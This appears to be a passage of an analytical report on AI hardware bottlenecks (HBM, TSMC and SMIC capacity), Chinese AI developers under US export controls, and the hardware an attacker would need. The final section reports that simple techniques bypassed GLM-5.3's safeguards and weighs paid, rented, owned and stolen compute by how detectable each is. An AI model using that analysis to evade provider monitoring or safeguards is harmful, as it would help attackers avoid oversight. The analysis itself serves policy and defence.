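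HBM became the limit as chips with much more memory replaced older ones. The B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB on the H100. Nvidia's HBM purchases rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025 while the whole market only doubled, so its share of the world's supply went from 46% to 69%. The quarterly estimates are less reliable than the annual ones, especially for the end of 2025, where Epoch AI had to guess how much of Nvidia's stock of parts was HBM. But all three memory makers were effectively sold out, which supports the conclusion that HBM was the limit.

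In 2026, advanced logic became scarce as well. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, use the 3-nanometer process, so they compete directly with phone chips and other processors for manufacturing capacity. By September, TSMC was short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had already said in June that supply restrictions "are everywhere", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). He included the machines for making advanced chips, whose makers blamed shortages of their own parts.

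AI companies also have fewer buyers left to outbid. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other server and PC processors, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones made up 21% (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). If the AI designers' share of advanced logic was 10% in 2025, three doublings would bring it to 80%, and after that their supply could hardly grow faster than TSMC's factories. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, though it plans to put most new capacity into advanced processes.

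SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last through 2030, and it has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term agreements (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a fuller account of the company's October earnings call, adds that 14 customers have signed such agreements, usually for five years. SK Hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029.

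Those statements may overstate demand. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe they must sign now, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough. The company also counts sales it is still negotiating as "sold out". But the agreements involve deposits, so it can be fairly sure of selling more than half of what it can make in 2027 and 2028. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), an outside forecast, also predicts a shortage, with HBM shipments, measured in bits, growing by 50 to 60% in 2027 but still falling short of demand.

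For a forecaster, the long-term agreements matter as much as the total. A developer may find it hard to expand in 2027, even if it has the money, if neither it nor any chip designer it buys from has such an agreement.

### Why HBM takes so much money and silicon

HBM's share of component spending on the four designers' chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13 or 14%. If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the range for its share is 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end. The ranges overlap if every cost is wrong in the least favorable direction at once, but that is unlikely. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

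Memory's rising share of cost is only indirect evidence that memory is scarce. Most of the rise came from designers putting more memory on each chip to make it better at running large models.

A Micron engineer said at a conference in August 2026 that, for the same capacity, HBM also uses roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) attributes the extra area to HBM's many banks, the blocks that make up a memory die. HBM gets its bandwidth by reading many banks at once, and they all need data paths, power lines and vertical connections. The newest HBM die has 256 banks, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die. In return, one die of the previous HBM generation delivers 256 GB/s, about 32 times as much as a DDR5 die.

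TrendForce's wafer figures make it possible to check Micron's claim. At the end of 2025, HBM took 18% of DRAM wafers but supplied only 8% of the bits. The other 82% of wafers supplied 92% of the bits. Per bit, HBM therefore used

(18 ÷ 8) ÷ (82 ÷ 92) ≈ 2.5 times as many wafers

as other DRAM. The forecast for the end of 2026 gives about 2.9 times. That is close to Micron's figure, and the increase fits the engineer's remark that the gap is growing.

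When a memory maker moves a wafer to HBM, it loses almost three times as many gigabytes of ordinary memory as it gains in HBM. This reduces the supply for PC and phone makers, and also for AI companies, whose servers need ordinary DRAM beside the GPUs. Nvidia has halved the capacity of one ordinary DRAM module for its Vera Rubin systems because of the shortage.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These forecasts imply that the cloud companies will spend about 9% less on everything else in 2027 than in 2026. This drop is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expectation that demand for processors will exceed supply by even more. The price forecast for memory may be too high, or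 the cloud companies may spend more than TrendForce expects.

### The same memory in different chips

While HBM is the limit, a designer has to choose between making more chips and putting more memory on each. Suppose the memory makers can supply 288 million GB. That is enough for a million B300s or, at 141 GB each, about 2.04 million H200s. Failed packages would reduce both numbers slightly. The B300 has about 2.4 times the 8-bit arithmetic of an H200 and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 4.8 for the H200:

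| Use of 288 million GB of HBM | Chips | Total 8-bit arithmetic | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.04 million | 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 9.8 million TB/s |
| B300 | 1.00 million | 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 8.0 million TB/s |

The option with H200s has twice as many chips as the one with B300s, but it provides only 23% more bandwidth and about 15% less arithmetic. Someone who counted only chips would think it was twice as good. A company that mostly uses models to answer users (decode) might prefer the H200s, and one that mostly trains models would prefer the B300s.

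The two options also need similar amounts of logic. A B300 has two processor dies, each about as large as the H200's single die, so the B300s use 2 million dies and the H200s use 2.04 million.

The H200s have more bandwidth because bandwidth depends on the number and speed of HBM stacks, not their height. Each H200 has six stacks and each B300 has eight taller ones, so the H200s have 12.3 million stacks in total and the B300s have 8 million.

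The result depends on the number format. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, while a B300 can do about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. For work that tolerates 4-bit calculation, the B300s offer 3.7 times as much arithmetic as the H200s. They also come in racks of 72 linked chips, which makes them far better at serving large mixture-of-experts models. Few large operators would therefore choose the H200s to get 23% more bandwidth.

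Nvidia faces a choice like this. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, reports that Nvidia has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of 8-layer stacks for its Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia announced 1 TB of HBM for Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report that it has tested versions with as little as 192 GB.

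A Rubin GPU has about as much HBM as a B300. If its HBM stacks had 8 layers instead of 12, it would have 192 GB instead of 288, and its bandwidth would stay the same if the shorter stacks ran at the same speed. The 288 million GB would then be enough for 1.5 million GPUs instead of a million, with 50% more total bandwidth and arithmetic.

Making those GPUs would take 50% more 3-nanometer wafers and packaging. If TSMC could supply only 20% more, Nvidia would do best to make 1.2 million GPUs with an average of 240 GB each, using 8 layers on some and 12 on others. When designers can adjust the ratio of memory to logic like this, they tend to run out of both at about the same time, which helps explain why both were scarce in 2026.

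Shorter stacks also leave less memory for the KV caches of ongoing conversations. If a model's parameters take up 100 GB on every GPU, a million GPUs with 288 GB each have 188 million GB left for KV caches, while 1.5 million GPUs with 192 GB each have only 138 million GB left. Operators can recover some of the lost space by spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs.

Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks suggests that memory was limiting it more than logic was. If logic had been the tighter limit, Nvidia would have had reason to put more memory on each chip. However, TrendForce explains the interest differently, saying that memory makers may not get the 12-layer version of the next HBM generation qualified and into volume production on time, and that Nvidia cares more about Rubin Ultra's memory speed than about shipping more units. SK Hynix does say that customers want shorter stacks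 so that they can build more AI systems from a limited supply of HBM. It adds that more stacks need more base dies and assembly work, so saving memory this way puts more demand on other parts of manufacturing.

### Electricity and data centers

Finished chips also need data centers with enough electricity to run them. In October 2026, TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after accounting for electricity, data-center construction and its customers' finances. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the statement, adds that TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check on power and building projects. TSMC wants investors to believe in the demand, but it is also spending $60 to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and would lose heavily if there were nowhere to install the chips. SK Hynix cites a forecast that the power capacity secured by large cloud companies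 will more than double in 2027, faster than TrendForce's figure of 50 to 60% growth for HBM.

Investors are less sure. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-2026, partly because of bottlenecks in data-center construction. On current evidence, chips limit the world's total computing capacity more than electricity does, but power or construction can still be the main limit for a particular company or region.

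## A worked assessment of Chinese AI developers

US export rules keep the best chips, memory and chipmaking machines from Chinese AI developers, so their limits differ from those of the world as a whole. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, makes the Ascend line. It increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, for processor dies and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, for HBM. Huawei's yearly output can be estimated separately from its supply of dies and its supply of HBM, and the lower estimate is the limit.

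### How many chips SMIC's dies allow

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each. By the usual geometric formula, a wafer has room for about 143 of them. SMIC doesn't publish how many work. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of the 137-square-millimeter dies for one of Huawei's phone chips work. At the same density of flaws, the working share for the larger Ascend dies would be

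0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%

With two dies per chip and 80% of packages working, the rate Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, each wafer yields about 20 finished chips.

In 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The end-of-2025 figure suits chips finished in 2026, because SMIC takes a long time to make them. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes.

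SMIC also has to divide its wafers among Huawei's Ascend AI chips, phone chips and chips for Huawei's rivals. One rival, Cambricon, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In its baseline scenario, SemiAnalysis allots Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month.

| Wafers a month for Ascend | Share of dies that work | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35% | 1.2 million |
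| 20,000 | 15% | 2.1 million |
| 20,000 | 35% | 4.8 million |
| 45,000 (all of SMIC's advanced capacity) | 35% | 10.9 million |

Huawei also had a stock of dies that TSMC had made for it despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated the number at 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. If every Ascend chip that Epoch AI counts from late 2024 through 2025 used these dies, about a million were left, enough for about 400,000 older Ascend 910C chips. The actual number left is uncertain because SMIC made some of the dies in the chips Epoch AI counts, and Huawei had already used some TSMC dies earlier in 2024.

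### How many chips the memory allows

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM just before US controls on it took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates the total stockpile at about 13 million stacks of 16 GB and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production through 2025 would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs if each uses eight stacks and 80% of packages work.

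That remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the size of the stockpile. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives a SemiAnalysis estimate of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. With that number, the same calculation leaves enough HBM for only about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM spared part of the stockpile in 2025.

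The estimates for Chinese-made HBM disagree even more. Epoch AI calculates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with HBM. The calculation relies on a forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions reduce the estimate fourfold.

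Other observers doubt that China makes HBM in volume. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker did so as of late November, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Choi Jeong-dong of the analysis firm TechInsights expects CXMT to use most of its new capacity for ordinary memory for now, according to iNews24's *AI가 바꾼 공식* (2026). Huawei may have its own supplier. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays reports that Huawei runs memory factories with the state-controlled company SwaySure, though Huawei denies this.

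These disagreements give the following range for Ascends with HBM in 2026. The low case uses the smaller stockpile and no Chinese HBM, while the high case assumes that CXMT's forecast rate applied all year without any delay:

| Source of HBM | Low case | Epoch AI's median | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, with the part spared by smuggling in 2025 | 300,000 | 430,000 | 430,000 |
| CXMT and XMC | 0 | 240,000 | 960,000 |
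| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 380,000 | 750,000 | 1.47 million |

The smuggling row is close to guesswork. Epoch AI derived it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts and calls it a scenario.

Even the high case is well below the 4.8 million chips that 20,000 wafers a month would allow, so HBM is the likely limit. Huawei's behavior also suggests this. State media reported in September that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 (Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*), three quarters early. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie (2026)) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of that chip to bring their own HBM. Huawei would have no reason to ask for that if it were short of dies instead.

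Huawei also planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, which fits less well with HBM being the limit. This version is for prefill and uses slower, more plentiful memory, so if SMIC can make dies for nearly 5 million chips, a shortage of HBM can't be what stops Huawei from making more of them. Perhaps few customers want a chip that is poor at decode, or perhaps packaging or good dies are scarcer than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit through 2028 and notes that its projections are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first.

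Epoch AI estimates that the 2026 total, including the 950PRs, is between 1.1 and 2.2 million chips, with a median of 1.5 million. The median matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites.

### The gap in arithmetic and in bandwidth

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, only four times as many as Huawei. But each is much faster. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100 from 2022. To compare total output, Epoch AI converts it into H100-equivalents. The same can be done with memory bandwidth by dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s:

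| Chips made in 2026 | Units | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR (1.6 TB/s) | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 910C (3.2 TB/s) | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| Ascend 950DT (4 TB/s) | 320,000 | 160,000 | 380,000 |
| Huawei total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |
| Nvidia total | 5.9 million | 23 million | About 20 million |

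Nvidia's lead is 26-fold by arithmetic and about 17-fold by bandwidth. By memory capacity it is only about ninefold, if Nvidia's chips average 288 GB. Huawei's chips are therefore less far behind at holding and running large models than at training them. (The 910C seems stronger than the newer 950 partly because Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, since it has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.)

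The choice of measure matters more if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's output would then have nearly 200 times the arithmetic capacity of Huawei's 240,000 chips and 71 times their bandwidth.

US supply also includes chips from other designers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

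By 2028, memory may no longer be Huawei's main problem. Epoch AI breaks the arithmetic gap into two factors:

| Using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per GB | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total gap in arithmetic | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

The second factor grows because Nvidia's chips keep improving, while export controls on lithography machines limit SMIC to 5- to 7-nanometer-class processes. Once that factor dominates, more HBM helps less. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei could spend over $40 billion in 2028 to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to it, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

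Huawei has responded by linking more chips. Its current large system joins 384 Ascends, and the next is meant to join up to 8,192, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. Linking so many chips suits mixture-of-experts models, but distant chips in the larger system will have to share parts of the network, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows them down.

### Foreign chips, bought or rented

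The comparison with Huawei's output is inconclusive because Chinese developers don't use only Huawei's chips, and many prefer Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, counting everything that customs records and estimates of Chinese production capture. This sevenfold gap is much smaller than the 26-fold gap in new production because China's share includes foreign chips.

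Legal purchases have since collapsed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the company's business in China that "we have now dropped to zero". US rules from January 2026 allow some licensed sales, on conditions published in the Federal Register. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US users.

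Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad. A company can train a model in a data center in Malaysia, for example, without importing the chips, so the sevenfold figure leaves this computing power out of China's share.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company.

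Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s or three racks of B300s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an owner switches chips it already has to Chinese customers. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

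The threshold allows experiments but leaves very little room for training leading models. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 111,000 chip-days, so 760 H100s would need almost five months to repeat it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of 600 H100s before training began. A developer could rent just under the limit in several unconnected data centers, but the chips in different centers could not work together on one training run.

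Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the time between releases depends mainly on how long the computing takes, then, as a rough inference, at least half of Moonshot's computing power is overseas. The company may get licenses or find other chips.

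### The gap between the models

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a public closed model had scored as high on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon can buy any chips it wants.

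Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 4.4 months on the length of tasks that models can complete. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks and found an average gap of just under five months. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so these figures are a fair guide to China's position, though Chinese developers may have stronger models that they haven't released.

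How long a lag should the hardware gap cause? In the earlier illustration, more chips and better methods together gave a leading developer the equivalent of 7.5 times the compute each year. If followers had equally good methods, their lag would be

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(7.5)

| Gap in compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 26-fold (Huawei's 2026 output against Nvidia's) | 19 months |
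| 7-fold (computing power located in China and the United States) | 12 months |
| 2.3-fold | 5 months |
| 1.7-fold | 3 months |

The measured lag of three to five months is what one would expect from a gap of about twofold. The difference is too large to ignore, even though the formula is crude. It compares whole countries and leaves out the share of computing power each company uses for training. American developers also use a great many chips to serve customers.

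### Why the models are closer than the hardware

Chinese developers are good at saving compute. DeepSeek-V3 needed an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, and Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times. But Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and American developers can use them on more chips. Efficiency can therefore explain a lasting advantage only if the leaders are slow to copy these methods or have less reason to save compute.

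Distillation explains more, because it helps only followers, and their lag then depends partly on how soon they get access to the leader's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become better at blocking distillation, and The Business Times reports that this was part of the reason Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.AI's delay and Moonshot's switch are rough evidence that distillation matters to both companies.

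If Moonshot gets half or more of its computing power overseas, neither Huawei's output nor the stock of chips in China is a good measure of the computing power it had to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 26-fold gap in particular is very weak evidence about models that developers trained on Nvidia chips.

Finally, benchmarks may overstate how close the followers are to the frontier. A developer can train for well-known tests, and a frontier lab may have reached the same score months earlier with a model it kept private, as Raschka notes. In June, Dborin found that the gap was closing on a popular overall index but had stayed flat across the 18 separate benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different periods by one fixed set of tests. On cybersecurity the gap is wider, at six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models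 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Still, Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow, so the followers' progress is not limited to test scores.

All these measures also compare each country's best model, and a country can have an excellent model without having the chips to run many copies of it. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models doesn't show that China has those chips, since companies elsewhere can run the models on their own hardware.

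### Whether the limits are late or weak

On one reading, hardware limits constrain Chinese developers, but with a delay. The controls left them with stockpiles of HBM and TSMC dies, and with access to overseas data centers. Epoch AI expects the HBM to run out in 2026, the dies should be nearly gone, and the new rule threatens the overseas access. The models of late 2026 relied on hardware that will be harder to replace, so the gap should widen in 2027 and 2028.

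On the other reading, hardware matters less than the policymakers behind the controls assume. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, yet Dborin's average gap barely changed. Chinese developers repeatedly found new ways to keep pace, and a follower needs much less compute than a leader. If that continues, that gap will stay at a few months even as the hardware gap grows.

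| What to watch in 2027 | If the limits bind with a delay | If they matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models on the day of release | Grows well beyond five months | Stays between two and five months |
| Time between Moonshot's major releases | A year or more | About six months |
| Large models trained entirely on Ascends | Rare, late or clearly weaker | As good as those trained on Nvidia chips |
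| Results on new or private tests | Fall further behind than on familiar ones | About as close as on familiar ones |

The lag should be measured on release day because it grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. If Moonshot released models once a year instead of every six months, and each was still two months behind at release, its average lag would rise from five months to eight.

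A wider gap in 2027 would not by itself prove that chips were the cause, because the blocks on distillation tightened at almost the same time as the rule on remote access. If companies that keep their foreign chips fall behind as fast as those that lose them, the blocks on distillation are the better explanation.

For now, the evidence better supports the delayed reading. Moonshot, which has the best open-weight model, reportedly expects to slow down without foreign chips, and Huawei can't supply enough HBM for its own next product. The three-month gap shows how well Chinese developers did with the hardware they had, much of it foreign, so it is weak evidence about how they would do with Huawei's chips alone.

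## Estimating the hardware an attacker needs

Chip shortages slow a developer like Moonshot because it has to train each new model. Most attackers can use a model that someone else has trained, so they only need the means to access or run one.

### Four ways to reach a model

| Route | What limits the attacker | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service | The provider's safeguards and usage limits, and hardly any hardware | The provider, which can usually see the requests |
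| Rented chips running an open-weight model | Money, and the supply of linked chips with enough memory | The rental firm, which knows who is paying and for how many chips, but seldom what the model writes |
| Owned hardware running an open-weight model | Memory capacity, and therefore the purchase price | The seller, at the time of purchase |
| Stolen computing time | How long the theft goes undetected | The owner, from the bill or the extra load |

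Using a model through a paid service costs an attacker very little. In the July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

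The main obstacle on this route is the provider, and some providers are much easier to get past than others. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

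Independent companies also host open-weight models. One of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A 100-million-token attack would be less than one part in 400,000 of a day's traffic, too little to stand out by volume, so the company would have to recognize it by its content or the customer's behavior.

An attacker who runs the model privately avoids this scrutiny but pays more per token. Yuan and Long estimate that a single eight-GPU server costs about 80 times as much per token as a large, busy cluster. The server draws about 5 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric ovens, so the electricity company has no reason to notice it. AISI points out that nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded model on a private system.

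Stolen computing time is useful mainly when it comes from data centers. A hijacked cloud account gives the thief the same hardware as a paying customer until the owner notices the charges. Ordinary PCs are much less useful, even in large numbers. If each has 8 GB of memory to spare, a 500 GB model has to be split across 63 of them, and every token has to pass through all 63 in turn. If each step across the internet takes 20 milliseconds, the model would generate less than one token a second.

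### From a model's size to a machine

Anyone who runs a model privately needs a machine that can hold it. Three steps give a rough estimate of what a machine can do. A "copy" here means one conversation or agent working independently. Copies on a machine share one set of parameters, but each needs its own KV cache.

1. Memory capacity decides whether the model runs at all:

   memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + copies × tokens per copy × cache per token

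2. Memory bandwidth decides how fast each copy writes:

   tokens per second = bandwidth actually achieved ÷ bytes read for each new token

3. Arithmetic throughput limits how many copies can work at once, if memory has room for them:

   tokens per second, all copies together = arithmetic actually achieved ÷ operations per token

Small machines usually run out of memory first, so the third step matters mainly for large clusters and for agents that read a lot of new material.

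Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open-weight model from the roofline example, is a convenient test case because Epoch AI has published detailed measurements of its design and it still fits on a common server. It is no longer the best open model. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB. Its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a copy with 32,000 tokens of text needs another 1.1 GB.

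### Three budgets

The table applies these steps to a good laptop, a server with eight H100s and a thousand rented H100s. The estimate for the thousand H100s assumes ten groups of 96 linked GPUs, each group sharing one set of parameters, with 40 GPUs left over.

| | Laptop | Eight-H100 server | 1,000 rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 640 GB | 80,000 GB |
| Room for Kimi K2.6 | No | Yes, with 140 GB left for caches | Yes, in ten groups |
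| Copies with 32,000 tokens each | None | About 125 | About 64,000 |
| Writing speed of each copy | None | 13 tokens a second | 13 tokens a second |
| Total writing speed | None | 1,600 tokens a second | 800,000 tokens a second |
| Cost | Several thousand dollars | About $350,000 to buy | About $2,600 an hour |

The writing speed is the same in the last two columns because the memory is full in both. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory at the rated bandwidth, which allows each copy to write 42 tokens a second. Epoch AI's speed tests reached only 30% of the rated bandwidth, which lowers the speed to 13 tokens a second. Each copy would run faster if there were fewer of them.

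Yuan and Long cite measurements of DeepSeek-R1, a somewhat smaller model of similar design, that show roughly how far off the estimates for Kimi could be. The single server running R1 reached less than half the total speed estimated for Kimi. The 96-GPU cluster reached over three times the estimate, though probably with shorter conversations. The table's estimates are therefore accurate to within about a factor of three.

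#### The laptop

Kimi K2.6 would take up 125 GB even at one bit per parameter, so the owner of a laptop with 128 GB of memory has to choose a smaller model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks, rose from 10 for Llama 3 70B to 47 for a heavily compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The index has no natural zero, so a score of 47 doesn't mean 4.7 times the intelligence of a score of 10, but the improvement is large and happened with no increase in the laptop's memory.

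Speed is the laptop's other weakness. Yuan and Long list about 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth for Nvidia's RTX Spark, a 2026 chip for laptops and small desktops with 128 GB of memory. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion parameters per token at 4 bits must read 6 GB from memory for each token it writes. On this chip it can therefore write at most 50 tokens a second, or 15 at 30% of the rated bandwidth. If an attack like AISI's takes 100 million tokens, and the model writes a tenth of them and reads the rest, the writing alone would take nearly eight days at 15 tokens a second.

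#### The server

A single server can run 125 copies of Kimi K2.6, more than most small groups could supervise. The server's arithmetic speed hardly affects this estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that Kimi K2.6 needs roughly 90 billion operations to read a token, so eight H100s at 65% of their rated 8-bit speed can read about 114,000 tokens a second. The copies would have to read about 70 new tokens for every token they wrote before arithmetic became the limit.

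However, the server is too small for the newest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 TB at 4 bits each, so it would need three such servers.

#### A thousand rented GPUs

With 125 times as many chips as the server, the attacker can run about 500 times as many copies. The parameters take up most of the server's memory, while a group of 96 GPUs can share one set of parameters, which leaves over 90% of the group's memory for caches. Sharing requires fast links between the chips. If the attacker rents 125 separate servers without such links, each server has to hold all the parameters, and the number of copies falls from 64,000 to about 16,000.

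Arithmetic is also closer to being the limit in this case, because many more copies share each chip. It would become the limit if agents read more than about 17 new tokens for each token they write.

At Yuan and Long's estimate of $2.60 per GPU-hour, renting a thousand GPUs costs $62,000 a day or $1.9 million a month. A well-funded criminal group could pay for a day or a week. It would still have to find a firm with a thousand linked GPUs available and give a plausible reason for wanting them, so a rental firm has the best chance of noticing something odd at this budget.

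### Adapting a model compared with running it

Some attackers may want to change a model, for instance by training it further on specialized text. This requires little arithmetic, because training on a token takes only three times as many operations as running the model on it.

The table compares the tasks for DeepSeek-V3, whose training figures are public. The adaptation example uses 10 million tokens, and its chip-hour estimate assumes that the chips run at 5 to 35% of their rated arithmetic speed.

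| Task | Memory | H100s needed to hold it | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 10 million tokens | About 0.4 TB | One eight-GPU server | 1 to 80 |
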